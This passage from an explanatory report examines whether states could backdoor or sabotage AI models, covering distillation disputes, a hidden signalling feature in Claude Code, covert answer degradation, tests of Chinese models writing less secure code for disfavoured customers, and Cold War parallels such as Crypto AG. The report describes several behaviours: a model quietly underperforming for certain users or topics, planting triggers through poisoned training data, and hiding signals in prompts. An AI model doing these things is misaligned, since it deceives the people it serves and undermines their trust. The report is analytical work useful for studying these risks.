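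Some details in the advisory cannot be right as written. It states that DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. Both American models came out after mid-2025, and R1 came out in January 2025. DeepSeek may have used the American models' answers to train later versions.

Anthropic has published its own counts for 2026.

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
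|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Only Anthropic can check these figures. They also include exchanges made for different purposes, since Zhipu used most of its own to clean up answers it had already collected. But the growth is striking, even allowing for better detection. In an earlier disclosure, Anthropic attributed just over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek.

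Anthropic also found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' questions to Claude and presented its answers as their own models'. One of these customers, probably linked to the PLA, was analysing surveillance footage of one person from an archive covering hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Others were building a case-management system for a Chinese city's police, including a tool that compared people's movements with police records. These customers thought they were using a Chinese model, but a hosted American model was answering those questions, and Anthropic could have altered the answers without planting anything in advance.

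Subliminal learning is a smaller worry for these companies. Anthropic has never published Claude's weights, so none of them could have started a student from Claude without stolen weights. OpenAI has published the weights of some models, including GPT-oss-20b, which the advisory lists among the models Moonshot copied. A developer that built a student on GPT-oss and trained it on answers from OpenAI's hosted models might come closer to a shared starting point, but outsiders do not know how closely GPT-oss and the hosted models are related.

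A state would be most exposed if it adapted Alibaba's open-weight Qwen and trained it further on answers from a larger Qwen that Alibaba hosts. If the two models were closely enough related, the larger one could pass on traits that neither Alibaba nor the state could see in the data.

China rejects the accusations. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a commerce ministry spokesperson who called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. The ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The American agencies also accept that distillation is legitimate, but they object to the scale and to unauthorised access through proxy networks. The ministry's statement, as Xinhua reported it, did not address the proxies.

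### Could a supplier spoil the answers?

A supplier that suspects copying could deliberately give worse answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers in order to weaken the copy, not to plant a backdoor in it.

Anthropic has come closest to doing so. In March 2026 it accidentally released some of the source code of Claude Code, as the company confirmed to Fortune (2026). A developer who read the code, alex000kim (2026), found an optional feature that added descriptions of non-existent tools to the model's instructions. Anyone who recorded the traffic to train a rival model would also collect these false descriptions. The security company Trend Micro describes the same feature. The feature was optional, and the code does not show how often Anthropic used it.

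In June, Anthropic disclosed in the documentation for its newest models that the models would detect requests aimed at developing frontier language models and "limit effectiveness" without notifying the user. This applied the same principle to AI development in general rather than to copying in particular. AI researchers objected loudly. Anthropic apologised within days and promised to make the restriction visible, according to *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026).

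No company appears to have said publicly that it feeds copiers false answers. Anthropic's September report describes blocking requests, banning accounts, checking identities and replacing the model's full reasoning with summaries. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, cites early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data copiers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent. Semafor reports that OpenAI uses software and human reviewers to spot copying, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes how the company stopped an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning.

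Spoiled answers might not reach the student model. According to the advisory, the Chinese companies have sophisticated systems for checking the quality of what they collect and detecting countermeasures. They can run a program to see if it works, or compare two suppliers' answers to the same question. Subtle errors would be most likely to go undetected where no quick check exists, such as in a legal opinion or a summary of a political dispute.

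A supplier could also try to plant a backdoor. It cannot choose the copier's questions, but it can write both the trigger and the payload into a long answer. If 250 examples were enough, it would need to doctor only about one in 600,000 of the answers that Alibaba collected. Nobody has published a test of this against a copier that filters its data. Chinese companies release many of their models as open weights, so the supplier could download the finished student model and check whether the trigger works.

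Deliberately faulty answers would also harm innocent users. Anthropic's detectors wrongly flag fewer than 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), but that could still mean up to 1,000 in every million. Customers know when Anthropic blocks a request, even if they have to pay for it, but they would not know that they had received subtly faulty code. Copiers also use login keys stolen from legitimate companies, so a supplier that spoiled every answer on a suspicious account might sabotage the victim of the theft. The people who asked Moonshot or DeepSeek a question and unknowingly got Claude's reply would receive the bad answers directly.

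The damage could also spread back to the United States. Some American companies train their models on the output of Chinese ones, as Nvidia has done with Alibaba's Qwen. If an American supplier planted an error in its answers to Alibaba, the error could pass through Qwen into Nvidia's models, and Nvidia would have no reason to suspect an American source.

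## What have Washington and Beijing alleged, and what have tests found?

Nobody has publicly shown that a state planted a backdoor in a released AI model. Officials in Beijing and Washington have warned about each other's AI, but their published warnings mostly concern leaked data, censorship, copying and hacking. The closest thing to a backdoor trigger appeared in three tests, in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code for customers or groups that Beijing dislikes. Sabotage could explain those results, but so could political training or, in some cases, chance.

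### Beijing's warnings

In its June 2026 notice on relay services, the Ministry of State Security complained that some of these middlemen kept users' data on their servers without adequate encryption, Jiang reported. The complaint did not concern anything hidden in the American models. The ministry advised users to choose authorised platforms.

A month later, on 8 July, the industry ministry announced through its vulnerability database that it had detected "security backdoor risks" in Anthropic's Claude Code. According to *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026), the alleged backdoor could send users' locations and identity-related identifiers to Anthropic without their consent. The alert covered versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196, according to *China and the US now warn against each other's AI* (Constantin, 2026). The ministry told users to uninstall these versions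 or upgrade to one without the alleged backdoor.

The code was real. *Anthropic 回应 Claude Code 暗藏代码检测中国用户* (Yang, 2026) reports that, about a week before the alert, a Reddit user who had taken version 2.1.196 apart described how the code worked. Claude Code checked whether the computer used a Chinese time zone and whether a web address matched any of 147 entries on a built-in list. The list included Chinese technology companies and AI laboratories, such as Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax, and many relay services.

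Claude Code then hid the result in the system prompt, the instructions sent to the model with every request. If the time zone was Chinese, it wrote the date as 2026/06/30 instead of 2026-06-30. If the address was on the list, it replaced the apostrophe in "Today's date is" with one of three characters that look almost the same. One meant a Chinese address that was not an AI laboratory's, another meant a link to a Chinese AI laboratory, and the third meant both. The programmers had disguised this part of the code, and Anthropic's release notes never mentioned it.

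Each request could use one of four apostrophe characters, including the ordinary one, and one of two date formats, so it could carry one of eight signals, or three bits. That is enough for Anthropic to infer that a user is probably in China and may work for a rival, but far too little to carry a password or a document. The supplier of a hosted model, however, already sees whatever users type.

Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, confirmed the mechanism on 1 July. Yang reports that Shihipar called it an experiment, begun in March, to stop people reselling accounts and copying the model through distillation. Shihipar said the team had since introduced stronger measures and would remove the code in the next day's version. After the ministry's alert, Anthropic said it had never authorised users in China to use the tool, according to Chow (2026), in *Anthropic hits back after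 China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*. Hale (2026), in *China warns users of alleged 'security backdoor vulnerabilities' in Anthropic's Claude Code*, reports that the company defended the feature as a security necessity.

This was a hidden function in ordinary software, not a model backdoor. One person could find it by reading the program, and nobody has shown that it changed Claude's answers. But the marks did reach the model, so if Anthropic had also trained Claude to respond to them, an odd apostrophe could have acted as a trigger without the user typing it, and hardly anyone would have noticed. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, and a company that hosts its own model could more easily use its servers to act on the marks. If a state imports open weights, the software around the model could deliver a trigger in the same way.

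The ministry may have been confirming the Reddit user's work, since its alert lists the same range of versions. Anthropic's stated date for removing the code had already passed when the ministry issued its alert, and the ministry advised upgrading, which assumes that a version without the code existed. The alert came during a commercial dispute between Anthropic and Alibaba. Anthropic had accused Alibaba in June of trying to copy its models, and Alibaba had told its staff to stop using Anthropic's tools from 10 July.

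In September Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, in the journal of the country's internet regulator. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen called them signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking because such models speed up the search for weaknesses in software. Chen did not claim that anyone had used either model against China, and Martin reports no allegation of a backdoor. Hackers using these models would threaten a country whether or not it had imported any AI. Chen's first concern was the political threat of "hostile forces" using AI to spread rumours cheaply and in bulk.

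Beijing may still worry about triggers. Lohn (2026) argued in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that China's leaders are acutely aware that an AI system can carry its designers' worldview and might even respond to a trigger its developers control. Lohn infers this from China's requirements for its own AI developers. Those requirements are good evidence of concern about ideology but weaker evidence of concern about sabotage.

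### Washington's warnings

American politicians have made similar complaints about Chinese models. In *DeepSeek Unmasked*, the House Select Committee on China listed four findings, none of them about a planted trigger. The committee said that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China, slants its answers to suit the Communist Party, very probably copied American models, and appears to run on advanced chips from an American supplier.

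On 20 November 2026 the same committee and the House Homeland Security Committee published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies that use Chinese models. They come closest to alleging a backdoor in the last of their five findings, where they warn in the heading that the models' "behavior and security properties can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". That could describe either a backdoor or an accidental flaw.

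Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), based on about 20 of the report's 50 pages, summarises the evidence for this finding. Independent researchers found that certain Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. NIST and an American AI developer also concluded that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks by itself. Removing most of that model's safeguards cost an estimated $4,400 and cut the share of requests it refused from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent.

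The Zhipu evidence shows what anyone can do with a powerful model once its weights are public. So does an example in the committees' foreword, in which an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to break into several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026. Neither example involves a model harming the organisation using it. The committees' published case for hidden behaviour therefore seems to rest on other people's tests of code. They may know more than they have published, because they also wrote a classified annex.

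The committees are promoting a policy of barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and building American open-weight alternatives, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). They also consulted American AI developers, who are losing customers to cheap Chinese models. But some of their evidence comes from users of those models and is hard to dismiss. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told them that replacing a Chinese model built into a larger system could take up to six months, although it could replace most others almost at once.

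FDD's *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025) reports that NIST, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates foreign models, had investigated DeepSeek's security by November 2025. A general evaluation like this can measure how easily a model fails. To find a trigger, testers have to keep the task the same and change who or what the request mentions, as three private companies did.

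### CrowdStrike and the mention of Tibet

CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, ran the earliest of the three tests. In November 2025 it reported that DeepSeek-R1 was more likely to write code with flaws that an attacker could exploit when a request touched on subjects sensitive in Beijing. The rate was 27.2 per cent when the request mentioned Tibet and 19 per cent when it did not, a relative increase of 43 per cent, according to Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*. When asked for a web app for a Uyghur community centre, R1 left out logins.

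A buyer could easily miss an effect like this, because the same request can produce sound code, flawed code or a refusal on different attempts. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap between 19 and 27.2 per cent at the usual threshold of statistical significance, a tester would need about 400 answers to requests that mention Tibet and 400 to requests that do not.

FDD, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, suggested in the title of its piece that DeepSeek might be producing malicious code intentionally. The difference between the two rates is not evidence of intent.

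### Booz Allen's comparison of five models

The broadest test is Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code?* (2026). In May 2026 the company, a large US government contractor, gave eight programming tasks to four Chinese models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. The tasks included building a login system and finding ten flaws planted in a program. For its main comparison, Booz Allen kept the task the same and changed only the phrase in the system prompt about who the code was for. One of the 27 versions of the prompt named no customer, and others named a US federal agency, the Chinese government, a Uyghur human rights group, an organisation linked to Islamic State or a local football fan club.

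The table shows how each model's vulnerability score changed when the prompt named a US federal agency instead of nobody.

| Model | Change in vulnerability score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | −18% |

According to Booz Allen, three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when it was for the US government. But Claude's score also changed by 18 per cent, towards less vulnerable code. Either mentioning a federal agency leads Claude to write safer code, or scores can change that much by chance. If it was chance, the results for MiniMax and DeepSeek are weak evidence, and only Qwen3-Coder stands out.

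Booz Allen also had few usable answers, because refusals left only 1,016 of 3,389 test runs that it could score for vulnerabilities. An even spread over five models and 27 prompts would give seven or eight answers for each combination. The company repeated its key tests up to 15 times but gives no confidence intervals, so readers cannot tell how precise the 130 per cent figure is. Refusals could also distort the comparison, because if a model refuses some requests and not others, the remaining answers may come from a different mix of tasks.

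Booz Allen used a better control to study refusals. It wrote requests in pairs, such as one for a tool to detect a Chinese state hacking group and another for the same tool aimed at a Russian group. Refusing only the first would suggest that a model avoids offending Beijing rather than avoiding work for Washington in general. The company states that the Chinese models refused the Chinese version and accepted the Russian one "in all cases", but its own chart contradicts this, showing average refusal rates of between 8 and 80 per cent for those models. The selective refusals may well be real, but they are less uniform than Booz Allen claims, and they do not measure whether the code a model does agree to write is secure.

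In its report, Booz Allen admits that it saw no model insert a backdoor into code and has no proof that the flaws were intentional. It was less careful in its press release, where it claimed in the headline that Chinese models had "produced and obfuscated vulnerable code". The company has a commercial interest in the subject, since it promotes its own ability to test foreign models while recommending a ban on Chinese ones in government work.

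### Qwen3-Coder and the American contractor

Hirundo, a company that sells software for removing unwanted behaviour from models, tested Qwen3-Coder more closely in October 2026 and produced the 19 per cent figure that Arghire reported. Luria, writing for the company, says it repeatedly asked the model for the same web service, which had to let users sign up, log in and store a private secret. Hirundo then used BaxBench, a public benchmark, to run and attack each program, and counted a program as hackable only if an attack worked.

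Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote 190 programs for a US defence contractor and 190 for a Chinese one. Attacks succeeded against 70 per cent of the programs for the US contractor and 59 per cent of those for the Chinese one, according to Mimura (2026), in *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立*. If these percentages are based on all 190 programs in each group, the true gap is probably between 1 and 21 percentage points. If there were no real difference, a gap this large would occur about one time in 40.

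That would be fairly strong evidence from a single planned comparison, but Hirundo reports three, and each uses a different yardstick:

- Programs for the US contractor were 19 per cent more likely to be hackable than those for the Chinese contractor.
- Programs for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28 per cent more likely to let any user read everyone else's secrets.
- When the prompt also asked for secure code, programs for the US contractor were 27 per cent more likely to be hackable than those for a neutral customer. This test used only 70 programs per prompt.

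With five prompts and two kinds of flaw, there were 20 possible comparisons even before counting the security instruction, and on average one in 20 will pass the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance. Unless Hirundo chose its three comparisons in advance, the odds of one in 40 overstate the strength of the result.

The main comparison also leaves out the neutral customer, so Qwen3-Coder might have written worse code for the American customer or better code for the Chinese one. The third comparison supports the first explanation, but it uses fewer programs.

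Hirundo ran the weights itself, so nobody at Alibaba could have changed the answers as they came in, and any gap must come from the model. Hirundo then altered a copy of the weights to remove what it calls the model's alignment with the Communist Party, and all three gaps disappeared. One gap could disappear by chance. If the alteration had done nothing and the true gap were 11 points, a repeat of the main test would still miss the usual threshold for statistical significance nearly four times in ten. The loss of all three gaps is harder to explain by chance. Hirundo sells this treatment, but it has published the altered model, so other researchers can run the same test on both versions.

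The three companies' results agree only in part. Booz Allen and Hirundo both found that Qwen3-Coder did worse for an American government or defence customer, but one measured a 130 per cent rise in a vulnerability score and the other a 19 per cent rise in successful attacks. DeepSeek's results barely changed in Booz Allen's main comparison, but Booz Allen tested a newer version than CrowdStrike did and used a phrase about a US agency rather than Tibet. One of Booz Allen's 27 prompts did mention a Tibetan customer, but its chart does not show the result.

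### Sabotage, political training or chance?

AI-written code is so often insecure that any short test will show small differences between customers by chance, an effect that is easy to underestimate. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a test of four leading American models on 200 tasks designed to elicit a particular flaw. The models' code worked 83 to 95 per cent of the time, but it was both working and secure only 24 to 36 per cent of the time. Checkmarx, which sells software security, paid for the study.

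Booz Allen concluded that code from Chinese models was generally less secure, but *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), a much larger comparison that used no triggers, suggests otherwise for Qwen. In Python, 5.72 per cent of Qwen's samples were vulnerable, compared with 8.02 per cent for OpenAI's GPT and 5.55 per cent for human programmers, though Qwen's vulnerable samples contained more problems each than anyone else's. Qwen also did better than OpenAI's model in Java.

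Three companies using different methods found gaps in the same direction, so the gaps are probably not all due to chance. But all three sell security or model testing, and a company that found no gap would have had less reason to publish.

Political training is the most natural explanation for the results on Tibet and Hong Kong. Chinese law requires AI models to reflect "Core Socialist Values", as Booz Allen notes, so suppliers train them to treat certain movements as illegitimate. That training may also affect how a model performs tasks it doesn't refuse, much as training on insecure code may make a model behave harmfully in general.

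Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Booz Allen published extracts. When DeepSeek V4-Pro was asked for code for a Falun Gong organisation, its reasoning included that China had banned the group and that it had better decline. When MiniMax was asked for air-defence software, its reasoning included a rule against helping with military work, but it still wrote the program, using six software components that do not exist. That rule applied to any military, so a model that partly refuses defence work could write worse code for a US defence contractor without any hostility to the United States. However, this would not explain why Qwen3-Coder did better for a Chinese defence contractor.

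Hirundo's alteration also fits this explanation, since removing the political training removed the gaps. This does not rule out a separate backdoor, because retraining aimed at one behaviour can also suppress another. Kimi fits the explanation less well, because it refused politically sensitive requests but its code was no worse when the prompt named a US agency. Political training evidently does not always affect code, and it is unknown why it might do so in Qwen3-Coder but not in Kimi.

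If these gaps were deliberate sabotage, they would be poorly designed. An attacker who wanted access to American systems would gain little from a model that writes hackable programs for 70 per cent of its American customers when it already does so for 59 per cent of its Chinese ones. Any other hacker could also exploit the flaws, and a suspicious American tester would try the supposed trigger words first. But an attacker could easily deny such a weak effect.

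Better controls could separate the explanations. Booz Allen's prompts included an organisation linked to Islamic State. If Claude also writes worse code for that customer, that would show a model can do poor work for groups it has learned to avoid without anyone planting a trigger, but Booz Allen's chart does not show this result either. Testers could also vary the wording of the prompts. Political training should produce a gradual effect across related subjects, while a backdoor tied to one phrase should produce a jump when that phrase appears, though a backdoor planted on a whole topic might still look gradual.

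None of the three tests could have found a rare trigger like "old ropeworks", so they don't rule one out in any of the models. If a later test found one in Qwen, investigators would still have to establish who put it there.

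## What does the history of Crypto AG and other sabotaged exports show?

Governments have sold each other sabotaged technology and kept the sabotage secret for decades. In the best-documented case, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and some customers kept buying even after they grew suspicious. The case is good evidence that a state might be willing to put a backdoor in an exported AI model. It is weaker evidence that the backdoor would work, because Crypto AG's owners only had to listen in on messages and could choose which customers received weak machines.

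### How the CIA came to own a cipher company

Most of the details come from two leaked documents, a 96-page CIA history finished in 2004 and an oral history that German intelligence officials compiled in 2008. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) described both in the Washington Post, and the Daily Herald reprinted the article as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*. The source let the reporters publish only excerpts. Both histories come from the agencies that ran the operation and saw it as a triumph.

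The GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees intelligence, obtained its own copy of the CIA history. According to its report *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the document is undoubtedly authentic, although some details about Switzerland are wrong.

Crypto's founder, Boris Hagelin, had designed a portable cipher machine that American troops used in the Second World War. Over dinner in Washington in 1951, Hagelin made a secret agreement with William Friedman, a leading American codebreaker and an old friend. Hagelin would sell his most advanced machines only to countries the United States approved, and older, weaker models to the rest. The Americans would compensate him for lost sales.

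A 1957 memorandum in Friedman's papers, published by the National Security Archive (2020), describes a planned line of machines with several levels of security. "West-oriented" countries would get the strongest encryption of three groups. Friendly neutrals such as Finland would get weaker encryption, and countries of "doubtful orientation", including India, Indonesia and Egypt, would get weaker encryption still. Secret marks on the instructions would distinguish the versions.

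The instruction manuals may have weakened some machines. The Swiss National Museum's *The CX-52 cipher machine and an espionage scandal* (2020) states that the NSA, the American codebreaking agency, wrote alternative manuals for Crypto. The National Security Archive considers the exact method unknown but thinks the letters support this theory.

In the 1960s Hagelin needed help moving from gears to electronic circuits, and the NSA supplied it. In 1967 Crypto launched the H-460, an electronic machine whose inner workings the NSA had designed completely.

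A machine of this kind hides a message by combining each letter with a letter from a long, random-looking key. The NSA analyst Peter Jenks realised that a designer could make the key look endless while it actually repeated often enough for codebreakers to exploit. Suppose two messages, m₁ and m₂, use the same stretch of key, k. The coded texts are then c₁ = m₁ + k and c₂ = m₂ + k, and subtracting one from the other removes the key:

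c₁ − c₂ = m₁ − m₂

The result depends only on the two messages, and codebreakers can often separate them by trying likely words. The rigged algorithms sometimes cut the time to break a code from months to seconds. The weakness was always present, so it needed no trigger, and the NSA only had to intercept the messages.

In June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, bought Crypto AG for about $5.75 million and split the cost equally. A Liechtenstein law firm hid the new owners behind shell companies and bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds them. Only one member of the new board knew that the CIA was involved.

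### What the owners learned

Crypto sold machines to more than 120 countries, including Iran, India, Pakistan and several Latin American dictatorships. According to Miller, about 40 per cent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded at times in the 1980s came from these machines. Gizmodo Australia, citing a page of the CIA history, puts the figure for West German intelligence at 90 per cent.

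The intelligence was useful in several crises. During the Iran hostage crisis, which began in 1979, President Carter often asked the NSA how Iran's leaders were reacting to his latest messages. Bobby Ray Inman, then the agency's director, said it could answer about 85 per cent of the time. The United States later intercepted more than 19,000 Iranian messages sent through Crypto machines during the Iran–Iraq war. It also passed intelligence about Argentina to Britain during the Falklands War of 1982.

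The National Security Archive's *CIA's Minerva Secret* (2020) reports that the South American dictatorships in Operation Condor, a joint campaign against dissidents, used Crypto devices without knowing who owned the company. The leaked histories largely avoid the questions of what American officials knew about killings by such governments and whether they could have prevented them.

### Why customers did not find out

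Switzerland's neutrality helped Crypto win customers. According to the Crypto Museum's *Crypto AG (Hagelin) cipher machines*, the company could do business almost anywhere in the world. The GPDel notes that other states have little reason to expect a threat from Switzerland, which makes a Swiss company attractive cover for foreign spies.

Crypto also made at least two versions of its products, secure ones for friendly governments and rigged ones for everyone else. A friendly government that examined its own machine would therefore have found nothing wrong. The University of Warwick's *Operation Rubicon* calls this a "hierarchy of security" that protected richer countries and exposed the Middle East, Latin America and Africa. The partners often disagreed about which governments were friendly. The Germans were taken aback that the Americans wanted to spy on NATO members Spain, Greece, Turkey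 and Italy.

Most customers could not check the mathematics, and in 1979 the owners recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor, to devise weaknesses that were harder to detect. Under rules recorded in the German history, a rigged algorithm had to pass the usual statistical tests, and its flaw had to be plausible as a design or user error if anyone found it.

After the Falklands War, Argentina was convinced that its Crypto equipment was compromised. Widman flew to Buenos Aires, where he blamed an outdated speech-scrambling device and insisted that the main product was unbreakable. Argentina continued to buy equipment from Crypto.

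Some of Crypto's own engineers found the weaknesses. Juerg Spoerndli and Mengia Caflisch studied one model step by step and concluded that they could break its code by comparing just 100 characters of coded text with the original. Caflisch later designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA feared it would be unable to read the messages. The company had already built 50 machines with her algorithm, so it sold those to banks and put a rigged version in the rest. Another engineer, Peter Frutiger, apparently repaired the weaknesses in Syria's machines without permission. The chief executive dismissed him in 1977, after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian diplomatic messages.

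That same year a former head of research and development at Crypto told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned the company and had it weaken machines meant for export. The police asked the army's signals office for help, but it could not get a suitable machine from a neighbouring country until 1982. A year later the office reported that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering, although the circuits did not match the user's manual. According to the GPDel, the office then concentrated on machines used in Switzerland and had no resources left for the police inquiry.

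The Swiss government's own Crypto machines were secure, as far as the GPDel could establish. It attributes this partly to the authorities' ability to inspect and even influence the designs, which it thinks is possible only with a domestic manufacturer. But domestic manufacturers did not always supply secure devices. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* describes how another Swiss company, Omnisec, sold weakened devices to federal agencies, including the intelligence services, as the broadcaster SRF had revealed.

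### Arrest, suspicion and exposure

The owners were nearly exposed several times. In 1986, after a bomb killed two American soldiers and a Turkish woman at a West Berlin disco, President Reagan described messages between Libya and its embassy in East Berlin so precisely that other governments could tell the Americans had read them. Iran knew that Libya used Crypto machines and began to worry about its own.

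In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of Crypto's best salesmen, and held him for nine months. Bühler knew nothing about the rigging. Crypto agreed to pay Iran $1 million for his release, and the BND secretly provided the money. Back in Switzerland, Bühler took his suspicions to the press.

The Swiss federal police questioned Bühler and 20 other people connected with the company in 1994. Only two described tampering from their own knowledge, and the police never identified the owners. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known the owners' identity since autumn 1993, but told the police that it had no evidence of foreign intelligence involvement. It wanted to read messages encrypted on the weak machines itself, and later did so with American consent.

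Other countries also exploited the weaknesses. According to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), Denmark, Sweden, Germany, the Netherlands and France exchanged the weakened algorithms through a secret alliance called Maximator. The CIA had less control over who used the flaw as more countries learned of it.

At least six countries, including Argentina, Italy and Saudi Arabia, cancelled or suspended their contracts during the publicity of the 1990s. Iran, which had jailed the salesman, resumed buying almost immediately. Miller does not explain why. Replacing every machine in a diplomatic service is slow and expensive, and Iran may have had no supplier it trusted more.

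The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto because they suspected its links to the West. This protected their own messages, but American spies still learned a great deal about them from the messages of countries they dealt with. The GPDel reports that in 1988 Warsaw Pact intelligence services tried to obtain Crypto machines through intermediaries, perhaps to study them.

After Bühler's arrest, the Germans decided that the risk of exposure was too great. In September 1993 they agreed to sell their half to the CIA for $17 million, and the Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* dates the CIA's sole ownership from 30 June 1994. The CIA kept the company running at a loss until 2018. Many governments, especially poorer ones, had never replaced their old machines.

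When the leaked histories became public in February 2020, the security expert Bruce Schneier pointed out in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (2020) that people had long known that Crypto rigged its machines for the Americans, and that only the details were new. The operation had therefore survived about 25 years of fairly accurate press reports.

### A stolen backdoor and exploding pagers

Dual_EC shows that an outsider can take over someone else's backdoor. Dual_EC is a method for generating the random numbers that encryption programs use as keys. The NSA developed it, and NIST made it an American standard in 2006.

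The method uses two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve whose points mathematicians can add and multiply. At each step the generator has a secret number, s. It produces its output from sQ and its next secret number from sP. Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d such that P = dQ. Then

d · (sQ) = s · (dQ) = sP

Someone who knows d can turn one output into the next secret number and predict everything that follows, which is infeasible without d. The generator leaves out a small part of each output, but guessing the missing part takes only about 65,000 tries.

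In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out that anyone who knew a certain secret number could predict the output of Dual_EC, a standard random number generator, but they could not show that anyone had that number. In 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had deliberately weakened the standard. NIST withdrew its support for Dual_EC the following year.

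By then the American company Juniper had built Dual_EC into its firewalls, with its own value for Q. In 2012 an intruder changed that value, presumably to one for which the intruder knew the matching d. Anyone who knew d could decrypt private traffic passing through the firewalls. Juniper disclosed the tampering in December 2015. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that people involved in Juniper's investigation blamed hackers linked to the Chinese government. It is still unclear whether the NSA could exploit Juniper's original Q, but the intruder only needed to replace it.

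The pager attack in Lebanon was sabotage rather than spying. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, had turned to pagers because it feared Israel could track its members' mobile phones. Israeli intelligence used front companies to sell it thousands of pagers with explosives hidden in the batteries. On 17 September 2024 a message set them off, and the next day Hezbollah's walkie-talkies exploded too. The two attacks killed about 40 people, including children, and injured more than 3,000. In November 2024, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu acknowledged approving the pager operation.

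The explosions revealed that the pagers had been sabotaged, so Israel could not use the method on Hezbollah again. US officials told reporters that Israel had acted when it did because it feared Hezbollah was about to discover the explosives. Crypto's owners, by contrast, could keep their sabotage secret for decades and still collect useful intelligence every day.

### How far the comparison with AI models holds

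Crypto's owners had an easier task than someone who wants to sabotage a foreign AI model, because they did not need to send anything to the victim. A saboteur must get a trigger into the model's input. Triggering the pagers was easy because pagers are built to receive messages from outside, but a police model on a closed network might never receive the attacker's trigger phrase. Sabotage is also more likely to be noticed than eavesdropping, because it disrupts the victim's work.

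A backdoor that discarded police reports would fall between the cipher machines and the pagers. It could work many times if each lost report looked like an ordinary mistake. Widman's visit to Buenos Aires suggests that a customer may accept an innocent explanation even after losing a war.

Open weights are easier to obtain than a suspect cipher machine was in 1979. Anyone can download Qwen, and researchers in different countries can compare findings. But Spoerndli and Caflisch could follow each step inside Crypto's machine, and nobody can do that with a large model's billions of weights. A rigged cipher machine's weakness also affected everyday messages, so an expert could look for it in normal use, whereas a model's backdoor can stay inactive until it is triggered. Even when the whole Dual_EC method was public, experts could not prove that anyone held the secret number.

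Unlike most of Crypto's customers, importers of open weights can often weaken a backdoor without knowing anything about it, by retraining the model. Frutiger, by contrast, could repair Syria's machines only because he understood what was wrong with them.

Crypto AG could also sell Switzerland a different machine from the one it sold Iran. Everyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the same file, so an attacker has to rely on a trigger that others will not set off. Dual_EC is a closer parallel, because Americans and foreigners used the same standard and their safety depended on who knew the secret value d. Juniper's experience suggests that a backdoor's maker may lose control of it even if the secret is well protected. Someone who adapts and redistributes an open-weight model could similarly train in their own trigger.

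Hosted models are more like Crypto's machines because the supplier can treat each customer differently. The same is true of models built into equipment, such as Hikvision's video recorders, if the manufacturer prepares separate versions for different buyers.

The last difference is ownership, since nobody has shown that an intelligence service secretly owns a leading AI company. Crypto struggled to keep its secret with about 250 employees, and an AI company may have thousands, many of whom talk to outside researchers or leave for competitors. But a state may not need to own a supplier to influence its products. Hagelin cooperated with American intelligence for nearly twenty years before he sold Crypto. Later, Widman brought rigged designs to engineers who did not know that intelligence agencies had helped write them. An AI company's staff could likewise train a model on poisoned data without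 knowing who had prepared it. At Juniper, nobody has shown that the intruder had help from an insider, yet the company shipped the altered code to customers for about three years.

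## What could a trigger do inside a system of repression?

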